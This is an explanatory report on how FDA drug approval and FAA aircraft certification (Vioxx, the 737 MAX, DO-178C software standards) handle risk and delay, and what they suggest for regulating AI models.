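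The FDA prefers outcomes that matter to patients, such as survival or the ability to function. These can take years to observe, so companies sometimes measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as the size of a tumour, which they expect to predict the real benefit. This expectation can be badly wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors encainide and flecainide because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predicted death. In a randomised trial whose full results were published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

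### The rule of three and what trials miss

If n patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, we can be 95% confident that the side effect's true rate is below about 3 in n. This is called the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n patients escape the side effect is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is roughly 3 ÷ n. So if 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the drug may still cause it in up to about 1 in 1,000 patients.

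If no cases of a side effect appear among 3,000 trial patients, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 1 in 1,000. If ten million people then take the drug, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 10,000 cases. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects 1 person in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 patients, ten times as many as a large Phase III programme usually enrols.

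The rule also assumes that trial patients resemble those who will later take the drug, that the side effect shows up before the trial ends, and that somebody recognises it. Trials often leave out pregnant women, very old people and patients with several diseases.

Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck launched in 1999, shows what happens when nobody recognises a side effect. It was easier on the stomach than older drugs, and about 20 million Americans took it. In a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, published in 2000, 0.4% of those on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. No group received a placebo, so the trial could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation, and the drug stayed on sale with a changed label.

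Merck established by accident that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, in a trial of whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel. Of roughly 2,600 patients, 46 on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. In 2005, David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

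In the placebo trial, Vioxx caused about seven extra cardiovascular events a year for every 1,000 patients, well above the 1 in 1,000 detectable under the rule of three. But heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one saw nothing unusual. Only a comparison with similar people not taking the drug could reveal the harm.

Partly because of Vioxx, Congress gave the FDA more power in 2007 to order safety studies after approval. Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg found that companies had completed only 26 (31%) of the 85 follow-up studies the FDA had asked for on drugs approved in 2008 by 2013. Some of the others may not have been due yet, but five years is a long time for patients to take a drug with an open safety question. This supports the AI Now Institute's observation in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the agency's power over a company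 is greatest just before a product enters the market and falls sharply afterwards. A company has a strong reason to finish its studies while it is seeking approval, but once the drug is on sale, a new study is more likely to hurt the company than help it.

### Counting the cost of delay

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure wrongful rejection and delay. He used data from before 1962 to predict that about 41 new drugs would have appeared each year without the new law, compared with the actual number of about 16. He also found little sign that the law had kept ineffective drugs off the market, and estimated that its net effect on patients was like a 5 to 10% tax on their drug spending.

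The fall was real, but it is much less clear how much of it the law caused. The number of new drugs had started to drop before 1962, and it dropped in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, which had no comparable rule on effectiveness. On those figures, the law explains only part of the decline.

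A bigger problem with Peltzman's evidence on ineffective drugs is that it came from the market, such as whether doctors stopped prescribing new drugs as they gained experience with them. When the FDA and outside experts reviewed the evidence for about 3,400 products approved between 1938 and 1962, they found nearly a third ineffective. Doctors had apparently been prescribing many of these for years without noticing.

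Critics of the FDA often cite beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and lower blood pressure. The agency first approved one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until well into the 1970s. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay, says experts estimate that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year.

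Some patients surely died because they could not get beta-blockers. But the largest estimates concern people who had already had a heart attack, and researchers did not have convincing evidence until 1981 that beta-blockers kept such people alive. In the main American trial, 7.2% of patients on propranolol died, compared with 9.8% on placebo. The FDA approved a beta-blocker for this use the same year. Anyone who blames regulation for all the earlier deaths has to assume that doctors would have prescribed the drugs widely before anyone had shown they worked.

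William Wardell, a leading critic of the delays, estimated that one beta-blocker, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors had been able to prescribe practolol since 1970, but it damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens so badly that the maker withdrew it from general use within about six years. Americans who could not get the drug therefore avoided these injuries as well as missing its benefits.

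The beta-blocker case is also a poor guide to today's FDA. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that its median review took 306 days between 2011 and 2015, compared with 383 days at the European Medicines Agency.

The essay's more general explanation for delay is still a good one. People blame officials when an approved drug hurts someone, but hardly anyone blames them for the "invisible graveyard" of people who died waiting. AIDS patients made those deaths visible in 1988, when more than 1,000 people protested outside the FDA's headquarters. In 1992 the agency introduced accelerated approval. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* describes how this lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint and confirm the benefit in a later trial.

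### How strict approval should be

A trial usually counts as positive if a useless drug would have no more than a 2.5% chance of doing as well by luck. Regulators apply this threshold to most diseases, although the harm from approving a useless drug or rejecting an effective one varies enormously from disease to disease.

The table applies the reasoning behind Kaivanto's formula to a trial large enough to detect an effective drug 80% of the time at the usual significance threshold.

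| Chance the drug works | Which error is worse | Best threshold | Effective drugs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Both equally bad | 8% | 8% |
| 50% | Wrongful approval, 5 times | 2.4% | 20% |
| 50% | Wrongful rejection, 5 times | 20% | 2.4% |
| 10% | Both equally bad | 1.4% | 27% |

If a drug has an even chance of working, the usual approval threshold is about right when approving an ineffective drug is five times as bad as rejecting an effective one. That ratio may be reasonable for a new headache pill, but it is hard to defend for a drug that treats a disease that would otherwise soon kill the patient.

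Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) did a much more careful version of this calculation in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* They used American data on how many people each disease affects and how badly, compared this with the harm from a drug's side effects, and found the trial size and threshold that minimized expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the FDA's usual threshold, which they therefore judged too conservative for that disease. They found the usual threshold too aggressive for prostate cancer, which is often slow and treatable and for which the best threshold was between 1.2% and 1.5%.

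These figures depend on assumptions that a critic can reasonably reject. The analysis starts from even odds that a drug works, and the last row of the table shows how much stricter the best threshold becomes if most candidates are useless. It treats the harm of an ineffective drug mainly as its side effects, leaving out the money wasted on it and the patients who might have joined a trial of something better. It also doesn't account for changes in companies' behaviour. If one useless drug in four could pass, companies would have a reason to test many more weak candidates, which would worsen the starting odds. These criticisms weaken the particular numbers more than they weaken the case for setting different thresholds for different diseases.

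### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has since moved in the direction Isakov and colleagues recommended. In its June 2026 draft, the agency said it may accept more uncertainty about whether a drug works when the disease is severe or rare, or has no good treatment, and weigh that uncertainty against the risk of delaying an effective therapy. According to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), this can include a threshold looser than 2.5% if the company justifies it and the FDA agrees beforehand.

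The same draft makes one good trial plus confirmatory evidence the normal requirement, whereas the FDA had usually asked for two trials since the 1960s. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) announced the change in February, when Marty Makary was FDA commissioner and Vinay Prasad ran the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products. Congress had already allowed approval on one trial since 1997, and BioPharma Dive noted that many recent drugs had reached the market that way.

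Requiring a second trial screens out many useless drugs that pass the first by chance. A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at the usual threshold, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach this stage, half of them work, and each trial detects 80% of those that do. The FDA would approve 320 effective drugs and probably no useless ones if it required two successes, compared with 400 effective drugs and about 12 useless ones if it required one. In practice the difference should be smaller, because the draft requires either a highly persuasive trial or strong confirmatory evidence, such as a good understanding of how the drug acts on the disease.

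Other changes were meant to save time. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal tests for some drugs. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes a route the agency proposed in February 2026 for treatments designed for individual patients with rare diseases. In June the FDA asked for comments on a faster way to get permission for first tests on people. It also told companies to stop submitting more manufacturing data than those tests require. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) says that submitting only the required data can save 6 to 12 months.

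In June 2025 Makary introduced a voucher to cut the review of favoured drugs to one or two months. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, counts 22 drugs with vouchers and 12 approvals, several of them at least eight months early. Critics suspected that companies were getting vouchers in return for price cuts that President Trump wanted. In November 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the scheme, although the health department said it was continuing.

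By then the agency had staffing problems that new guidance could not solve. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that it had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs after losing large numbers of staff in 2025. Makary had resigned in May, and Bascom and Cooper (2026) reported in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* in December that the acting replacement was leaving too. An approval regime needs skilled staff, who can leave much faster than an agency can train new ones.

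It is too early to say whether the quicker approvals let through more harmful drugs. Merck sold Vioxx for more than five years before withdrawing it.

### The delay argument applied to AI models

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said the administration was considering releasing advanced AI models only once they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply to Hassett, argues that a process which takes 10 to 15 years for a drug would be absurd for models that "often come and go in just 10-15 months". It also argues that delaying a general-purpose model could do more harm than delaying a medicine, because it would slow progress in every field at once.

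The comparison of years with months is misleading because the 10 to 15 years include the drug's discovery and all the research on it. The corresponding period for a model would include its design and training. The fair comparison is with the FDA's review, which takes about a year. Even a year would use up most of a model's useful life, so the essay still has a point with the shorter figure.

The harm from a delay depends on what people can use in the meantime. If a developer replaced its best model every 12 months and a regulator took three months to review each one, the public would always be three months behind but could keep using the previous model. Patients waiting for the first treatment for a fatal disease have no earlier treatment to use.

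A three-month delay could still cause many deaths. If a new model would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, and review delays that treatment by three months, 25,000 people die whom it would have saved. The toll would be higher if the lost revenue slowed later research. This is the strongest part of the essay's case, and anyone who supports requiring approval has to accept that some people would probably die because of it, and that nobody could identify them.

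The main reply is that a drug mostly endangers the person who takes it, while a model can harm people who have never used it. The AIDS protesters were asking to risk their own lives, and a regulator could respect that choice. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients have not consented to the risk. The AI Now Institute makes a related distinction between the users of an AI system, who are often companies or public bodies, and the people they use it on.

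This also affects how much harm a wrongful approval can do. The number of people a drug injures cannot normally exceed the number who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. If a model helped someone make a contagious pathogen, the number of victims would not depend on the number of users, and withdrawing the model would not stop the disease. This is a reason to set a much stricter threshold in the table for such a model than for a pancreatic cancer drug.

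The distinction is not perfect. Thalidomide injured children whose mothers had taken it, and overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. Benefits also spread beyond users. A security expert who uses a new model to find a flaw in common software protects everyone who runs that software, and the essay reasonably suggests that such defenders should get powerful models early.

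The reply applies only to the few abilities that could injure large numbers of outsiders, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, so it does not justify requiring a developer to prove its model safe for every purpose. A review limited to those abilities could be much shorter than a drug trial, but the reply holds only if the review can find them.

The essay ends by arguing that any judgement of a model's safety should account for the benefits that delay would postpone. The FDA does something like this when it weighs a drug's risks against its benefits, but it has trial results on both. The AI Now Institute argues that developers should have to produce evidence of their systems' benefits, as drug companies have had to do since 1962. Without that evidence, a regulator deciding whether to hold back a model would have to guess what the public would lose.

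## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner has to be extremely safe the first time it carries passengers, so aviation regulators cannot expose a few hundred volunteers to it and count the injuries, as drug regulators do with a new product. The manufacturer therefore has to persuade the regulator beforehand, by calculation, inspection and testing, that the design meets a long list of rules.

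The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation in the United States, and flying under its rules has become very safe. By October 2019, only one US airline passenger had died in an accident in more than ten years, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). For this review, experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined how the FAA had approved the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in less than five months, killing 346 people.

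### From application to the first passengers

The manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, which is the FAA's finding that an aircraft design meets the applicable safety rules. The manufacturer and the FAA then agree on which rules apply. This list, called the certification basis, normally contains the rules in force on the date of the application, so that a later rule does not force the manufacturer to redesign a half-finished aircraft.

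When existing rules do not cover a new feature, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for that design alone. In 2007 it wrote them for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, because these could overheat and burn in ways that older batteries did not. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 two batteries failed within days of each other, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. The FAA grounded the 787 until Boeing redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box. Special conditions let a regulator deal with a new technology quickly, but they did not correct Boeing's estimate of the risk.

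For each rule, the manufacturer proposes a way of showing that its design complies, such as a calculation, a laboratory test or a test flight. If the method needs negotiation, the manufacturer and the FAA record their positions in an issue paper, and they must settle every issue paper before the FAA certifies the aircraft. Engineers load the wings to one and a half times the greatest force they expect in service, fire birds into the engines, and time how long a full cabin takes to escape through half the exits. Test pilots then fly the aircraft. Haynes (2026), in *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*, reports that the largest version of the MAX made nearly 1,000 test flights totaling more than 2,000 hours.

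The type certificate covers only the design. To build copies of it, the manufacturer also needs production approval, for which the FAA examines the factory and its quality controls. Even an experienced manufacturer has to satisfy the FAA again when it expands. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported in November that Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 assembly line. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in safe condition to fly.

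### Fixes, investigations and confidential reports

Once an aircraft is in service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires operators to inspect the aircraft, repair it or change how they fly it by a certain date. The FAA can also ground every aircraft of a type.

A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can only make recommendations, but it is free to criticize how the FAA writes rules and certifies aircraft because it does neither itself. Under an international agreement, investigations are meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and the country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation and publishes the results.

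Aviation authorities also try to learn from accidents that nearly happened. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA jet approaching Washington misunderstood how low they could safely descend and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. In 1976 the FAA and NASA started a confidential reporting system so that such warnings would reach other airlines. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty.

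### One in a billion flight hours

The FAA's rules require a failure to be less likely the more harm it would do. The table gives the limits from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance to manufacturers.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
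| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which engineers interpret as about one per billion flight hours. Also, no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to British officials who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They reasoned that a new design should therefore have fewer than one such accident in 10 million flight hours. Checking this for a whole aircraft was impractical, so they assumed that an airliner had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the risk, which came to one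 in a billion per flight hour. The FAA adopted the figure in 1982.

If 1,000 aircraft of one type each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would fly 90 million hours in all, and a failure at the limit would have about a 9% chance of happening in that time. This roughly fits the FAA's definition of an "extremely improbable" failure as one not expected to occur during the life of the whole fleet. But if the aircraft had 100 possible catastrophic failures, all at the limit, the fleet would likely have about nine accidents. The FAA says that its figures are not targets for the accident rate, and that the safety achieved in service since Concorde has been acceptable.

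Test flights cannot establish a rate this low. By the rule of three, 2,000 hours without a particular failure show only that it happens less often than about once every 700 hours. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often several would fail together.

Suppose a flight-control system has three computers, any one of which can fly the aircraft. Each fails on average once in 10,000 hours, and a flight lasts five hours. The chance that a given computer fails during a flight is 5 in 10,000, or 0.0005. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.0005³, or about 1.25 in 10 billion. Dividing by five gives a rate of 2.5 in 100 billion per flight hour, one-fortieth of the target of one in a billion. With only two computers, the rate would be 5 in 100 million, 50 times the target.

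This assumes that all three computers are working at take-off. If mechanics check one of them only every 1,000 hours, about 5% of flights will take off with it already broken. The rate at which all three fail then rises a hundredfold, to 2.5 in a billion. The FAA therefore limits hidden failures separately and requires regular checks for some of them.

### When parts fail together

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose one computer failure in 100 has a cause that disables all three at once, such as a loss of power or a shared design error. The aircraft would then lose all three about once in a million hours, which is 1,000 times the limit. A fourth computer with the same weakness would not help. To meet the limit, no more than one failure in 100,000 could have a shared cause.

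The DC-10 airliner had three separate hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces. In 1989 a fan disc in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three. The crew steered with the remaining two engines and reached a runway, but 112 of the 296 people on board died.

Manufacturers have to look for causes that could make several parts fail together, such as fire, bursting engines, leaking fluids and maintenance errors. The FAA asks them to use engineering judgment alongside calculations of how likely a failure is, and a low probability is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA also does not consider it feasible to calculate how often pilots will make mistakes, so if a design relies on a pilot to correct a fault, there is no reliable estimate of how often one of its main protections will fail.

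### A new system under a 1967 certificate

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. In 2011 Boeing decided to give it larger, more efficient engines instead of designing a new aircraft, because Airbus was already selling a more efficient version of its rival A320. Boeing applied for approval of the re-engined 737, the MAX, in June 2012, and the FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending the existing type certificate.

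When a manufacturer changes an approved design, it generally has to bring the changed parts, and any parts affected by the changes, up to the latest rules. The rest of the aircraft can stay under the old rules. This is sensible because decades of service have exposed many of the old design's faults, and manufacturers would make fewer improvements if each one required a completely new approval.

But assessing each change separately can miss how new and old parts work together. The MAX had two sensors that measured the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. They were the same as on the previous 737, and Boeing's changes did not affect them, so the rules did not require a new assessment, even though new software now depended on them.

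The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The new engines were larger and further forward than the old ones, and at high angles of attack they tended to push the aircraft's nose up. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where it had to move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Boeing did not update its safety analysis because it considered high speed the critical case.

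MCAS used only one of the two sensors at a time, so it could not detect that they disagreed. Whether the rules allowed this depended on how Boeing classified an unwanted activation. If Boeing had called it catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have ruled out relying on one sensor. Boeing instead classified it as major in normal flight and hazardous in more extreme manoeuvres.

Certification rules allow a hazardous failure no more than once in 10 million flight hours. Boeing assumed a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in an extreme manoeuvre and multiplied this by the chance that MCAS would fail, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 was low enough to meet the limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing test flights and was not meant for this purpose. Neither aircraft that crashed was in an extreme manoeuvre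 when MCAS first activated.

### Four seconds to respond

In its classification, Boeing also assumed that pilots would quickly correct an unwanted activation. Under FAA guidance, test pilots were to allow one second to recognize a fault and three more before reacting to it. Boeing used these four seconds as an estimate of how airline pilots would behave. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, or just over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing expected pilots to overcome easily. In ten seconds, MCAS could move the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees.

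The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the assumption that pilots respond within four seconds. The three-second reaction time included in that figure dates back at least to 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. NASA researchers found that working airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected something to go wrong.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which Democratic staff wrote in 2020 after an 18-month investigation, found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test, but acknowledged that Boeing had no duty to do so.

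Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. In 2013 Boeing employees had agreed not to emphasize MCAS as a new function, because doing so could mean "a greater certification and training impact". Extra training would have been expensive for Boeing because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

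In effect, Boeing treated the pilot as the backup for the sensor, but the two were not independent. A faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off a false stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, which made it harder for the pilots to work out what was wrong.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, including a manufacturer's own engineers. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that did this work. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to cover all of Boeing's airliners.

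The FAA at first let Boeing's unit approve about 40% of the plans for showing that the MAX complied with the rules. The FAA delegated more as the project went on, including safety documents about MCAS that it had originally kept for itself. Information about MCAS reached separate groups of FAA officials in many different documents, so few of them could see how the whole system worked. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

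The Boeing engineers who represented the FAA also depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. They were supposed to try to solve technical problems within Boeing's unit before going to the FAA. In 2016 one of them asked whether pilots could cope with repeated MCAS activations and what a faulty sensor might do. Boeing did not deal with these concerns properly, according to the House Transportation Committee, and the engineer did not report them to the FAA.

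### Two crashes and a late grounding

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to switch off power to the stabilizer's motor. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention switching off the power in the log. On the next morning's flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

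Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to stop unwanted movement of the stabilizer. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA still let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

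China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. Investigators had identified the problem after the first crash, but the FAA had not acted firmly enough to prevent the second.

The 737 MAX's design was not safe enough, though some people blamed the airlines and their pilots. Lion Air did have maintenance problems, and better-prepared crews might have saved both aircraft. But three of the four pilots on the two flights that crashed had each flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours, and the crew that survived the fault was lucky to have a third person in the cockpit to help.

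### How far the two inquiries agree

The House Transportation Committee and the Joint Authorities Technical Review both found that Boeing had relied on faulty assumptions and that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, but they drew different conclusions about the certification system. The committee blamed production pressure, concealment and a regulator too close to Boeing. The technical review was more concerned that the process involved checking thousands of details without anyone assessing the aircraft as a whole. It concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for changing an existing design, and that those rules were inadequate.

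One party's staff wrote the House report, and its language is often accusatory. But it draws on about 600,000 pages of records, and its account of MCAS is consistent with the more restrained findings of the international review. In a $2.5 billion settlement with the Justice Department in 2021, Boeing also admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

The review found that Boeing could follow many of the rules correctly and still produce a dangerous aircraft, so better enforcement alone would not have been enough and the rules themselves had to change.

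### What changed after 2020

The FAA lifted its ban on flying the MAX in November 2020, after 20 months. Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, activates only once per event, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column.

The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA cannot delegate work on a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. It also has to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the FAA's behalf, and managers may not interfere with those employees.

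Some reforms took much longer. In August 2024 the FAA updated its main rule on system failures, which an advisory group had recommended changing in 2001. In accompanying guidance, it asked manufacturers to document how quickly pilots would respond to failures. The 2020 law also required airliners certified from the end of 2022 onward to have a modern crew-alerting system. When Boeing could not get two more versions of the MAX approved by then, Congress exempted them. In return it required other improvements, including an additional source of angle-of-attack data.

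In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because factory workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. This time the fault was in production, not design. Nobody died, but the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month. In February, a group of experts appointed under the 2020 law found that Boeing had made it harder for managers to interfere with employees acting for the FAA, but that managers could still retaliate against them, for example through decisions about their pay.

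The FAA has since relaxed some of its controls. It had taken over the final airworthiness checks on the MAX in 2019 and on the 787 in 2022. In July, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reported that the agency was returning all of this work to Boeing and had raised the production limit to 47 a month. The FAA certified the smallest MAX in August, after a programme that began in 2018 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7*), and the largest in October.

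### Why strict rules suit aircraft

Aircraft certification works as well as it does partly because engineers understand the technology. They know how metal weakens under repeated stress, and airlines have recorded how often most kinds of part fail. The biggest errors in these cases came from new features, the 787's batteries and MCAS, with which there was little experience. Nobody has comparable failure rates for a frontier AI model, or a reasonably complete list of the ways it could cause a catastrophe, which makes it harder to set up an aviation-style regulator for AI.

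The rules also become stricter as more people are at risk. For the simplest single-engine private aircraft, FAA guidance has accepted a catastrophic failure rate of one per million flight hours, 1,000 times the limit for airliners. European regulators plan to apply the airliner standard to electric air taxis carrying passengers over crowded areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. But the most serious class on the FAA's scale starts at two deaths, so a failure that would kill 400 people has to meet the same numerical limit as one that would kill two. A regulator dealing with a technology that could kill many thousands would need classes above that one.

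Delay also causes fewer deaths in aviation than in medicine. The smallest MAX took eight years to approve, which was expensive for Boeing and inconvenient for its customers. Meanwhile, passengers could fly in other aircraft that were already very safe, so wrongful rejection is a much weaker argument against strict rules for airliners than for drugs.

### The case for delegation

Most aviation authorities let manufacturers do some of the work of certifying their own aircraft, mainly because manufacturers employ many of the people who best understand the designs. To replace the 1,500 Boeing staff who do this work, the FAA would have to hire many of the same engineers and keep their knowledge up to date as Boeing's technology developed. If it could not, certification would become slower and possibly less expert. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, set up after the MAX crashes, concluded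 that extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe, provided the regulator remains closely involved.

Some recent evidence supports this view. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA carried out the final checks on new aircraft in alternating weeks, and the FAA said that their findings were similar. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, argued that handing the checks back to Boeing would free FAA inspectors to look for defects earlier in production.

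However, these checks compare a finished aircraft with a design that the FAA has already approved. They do not show that Boeing's staff can be trusted to judge a new system whose dangers nobody has yet agreed on, especially when calling it dangerous would delay a profitable aircraft. The FAA can delegate the checks fairly safely if it keeps reviewing samples. To delegate judgments about new systems safely, it needs enough experts of its own to recognize when a manufacturer has misclassified a hazard.

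## How aviation and medical regulators approve software

Much of the equipment that aviation and medical regulators approve now depends on software. Unlike a wing or a valve, software doesn't wear out. A mistake in a program is there from the first day, and the program fails whenever circumstances trigger the mistake. Engineers can't run a hundred copies to see how long a typical one lasts, because every copy contains the same mistake.

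### The five levels of DO-178C

Most developers of airliner software follow DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. The FAA accepts it as one way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. The manufacturer first assesses how much harm a software failure could do, using the same classes of failure as for the rest of the aircraft. That assessment determines the software's level, from A to E, and therefore how many objectives the developer has to meet.

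| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every part of every condition |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Developers start from written requirements for the system, break them down into more detailed ones, and write code to meet those. They record the links between requirements, code and tests, so an inspector can trace a requirement to its code and tests, or a piece of code back to its requirement. Code that serves no requirement is suspect because it may do something nobody intended.

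Developers also write their tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests run. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* stresses that this measurement checks the tests and is not another form of testing. If the tests don't run some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

Suppose a program may reverse the engines' thrust if the aircraft is on the ground and either the wheels are turning or the pilot has overridden the check. Level C requires only one test that runs the instruction. Level B requires two, one where the whole condition is true and one where it is false. Level A requires four, to show that each of the three parts can change the result by itself. Trying every combination would take eight. For a condition with ten parts, 11 tests can be enough for Level A, compared with 1,024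 for every combination. Holloway explains that the Level A rule was a compromise between exploring all the logic and what developers could practically do.

### A certificate for the process

A developer who has met all 71 objectives still has not shown how often the software will fail. DO-178C explicitly warns that a software level does not imply a failure rate (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). The computer scientist John Rushby found this puzzling because the FAA limits a catastrophic failure to about one in a billion flight hours, but developers of the most critical software only have to supply more evidence that it is correct (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). He summed up the thinking behind such standards as "we'll show how hard we've tried" (Rushby, *Scientific Certification*).

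One way to connect extra checking to a failure rate is to say that it raises the chance that the software contains no dangerous mistake. Suppose experts put the chance of such a mistake at one in 1,000, and tests indicate that a program with one would fail less than once in 100,000 hours. The chance of a failure in any given hour is then below 0.001 × 0.00001, or one in 100 million. But the one in 1,000 is an opinion, and nobody has counted how many Level A programs contained dangerous mistakes and compared them with Level B.

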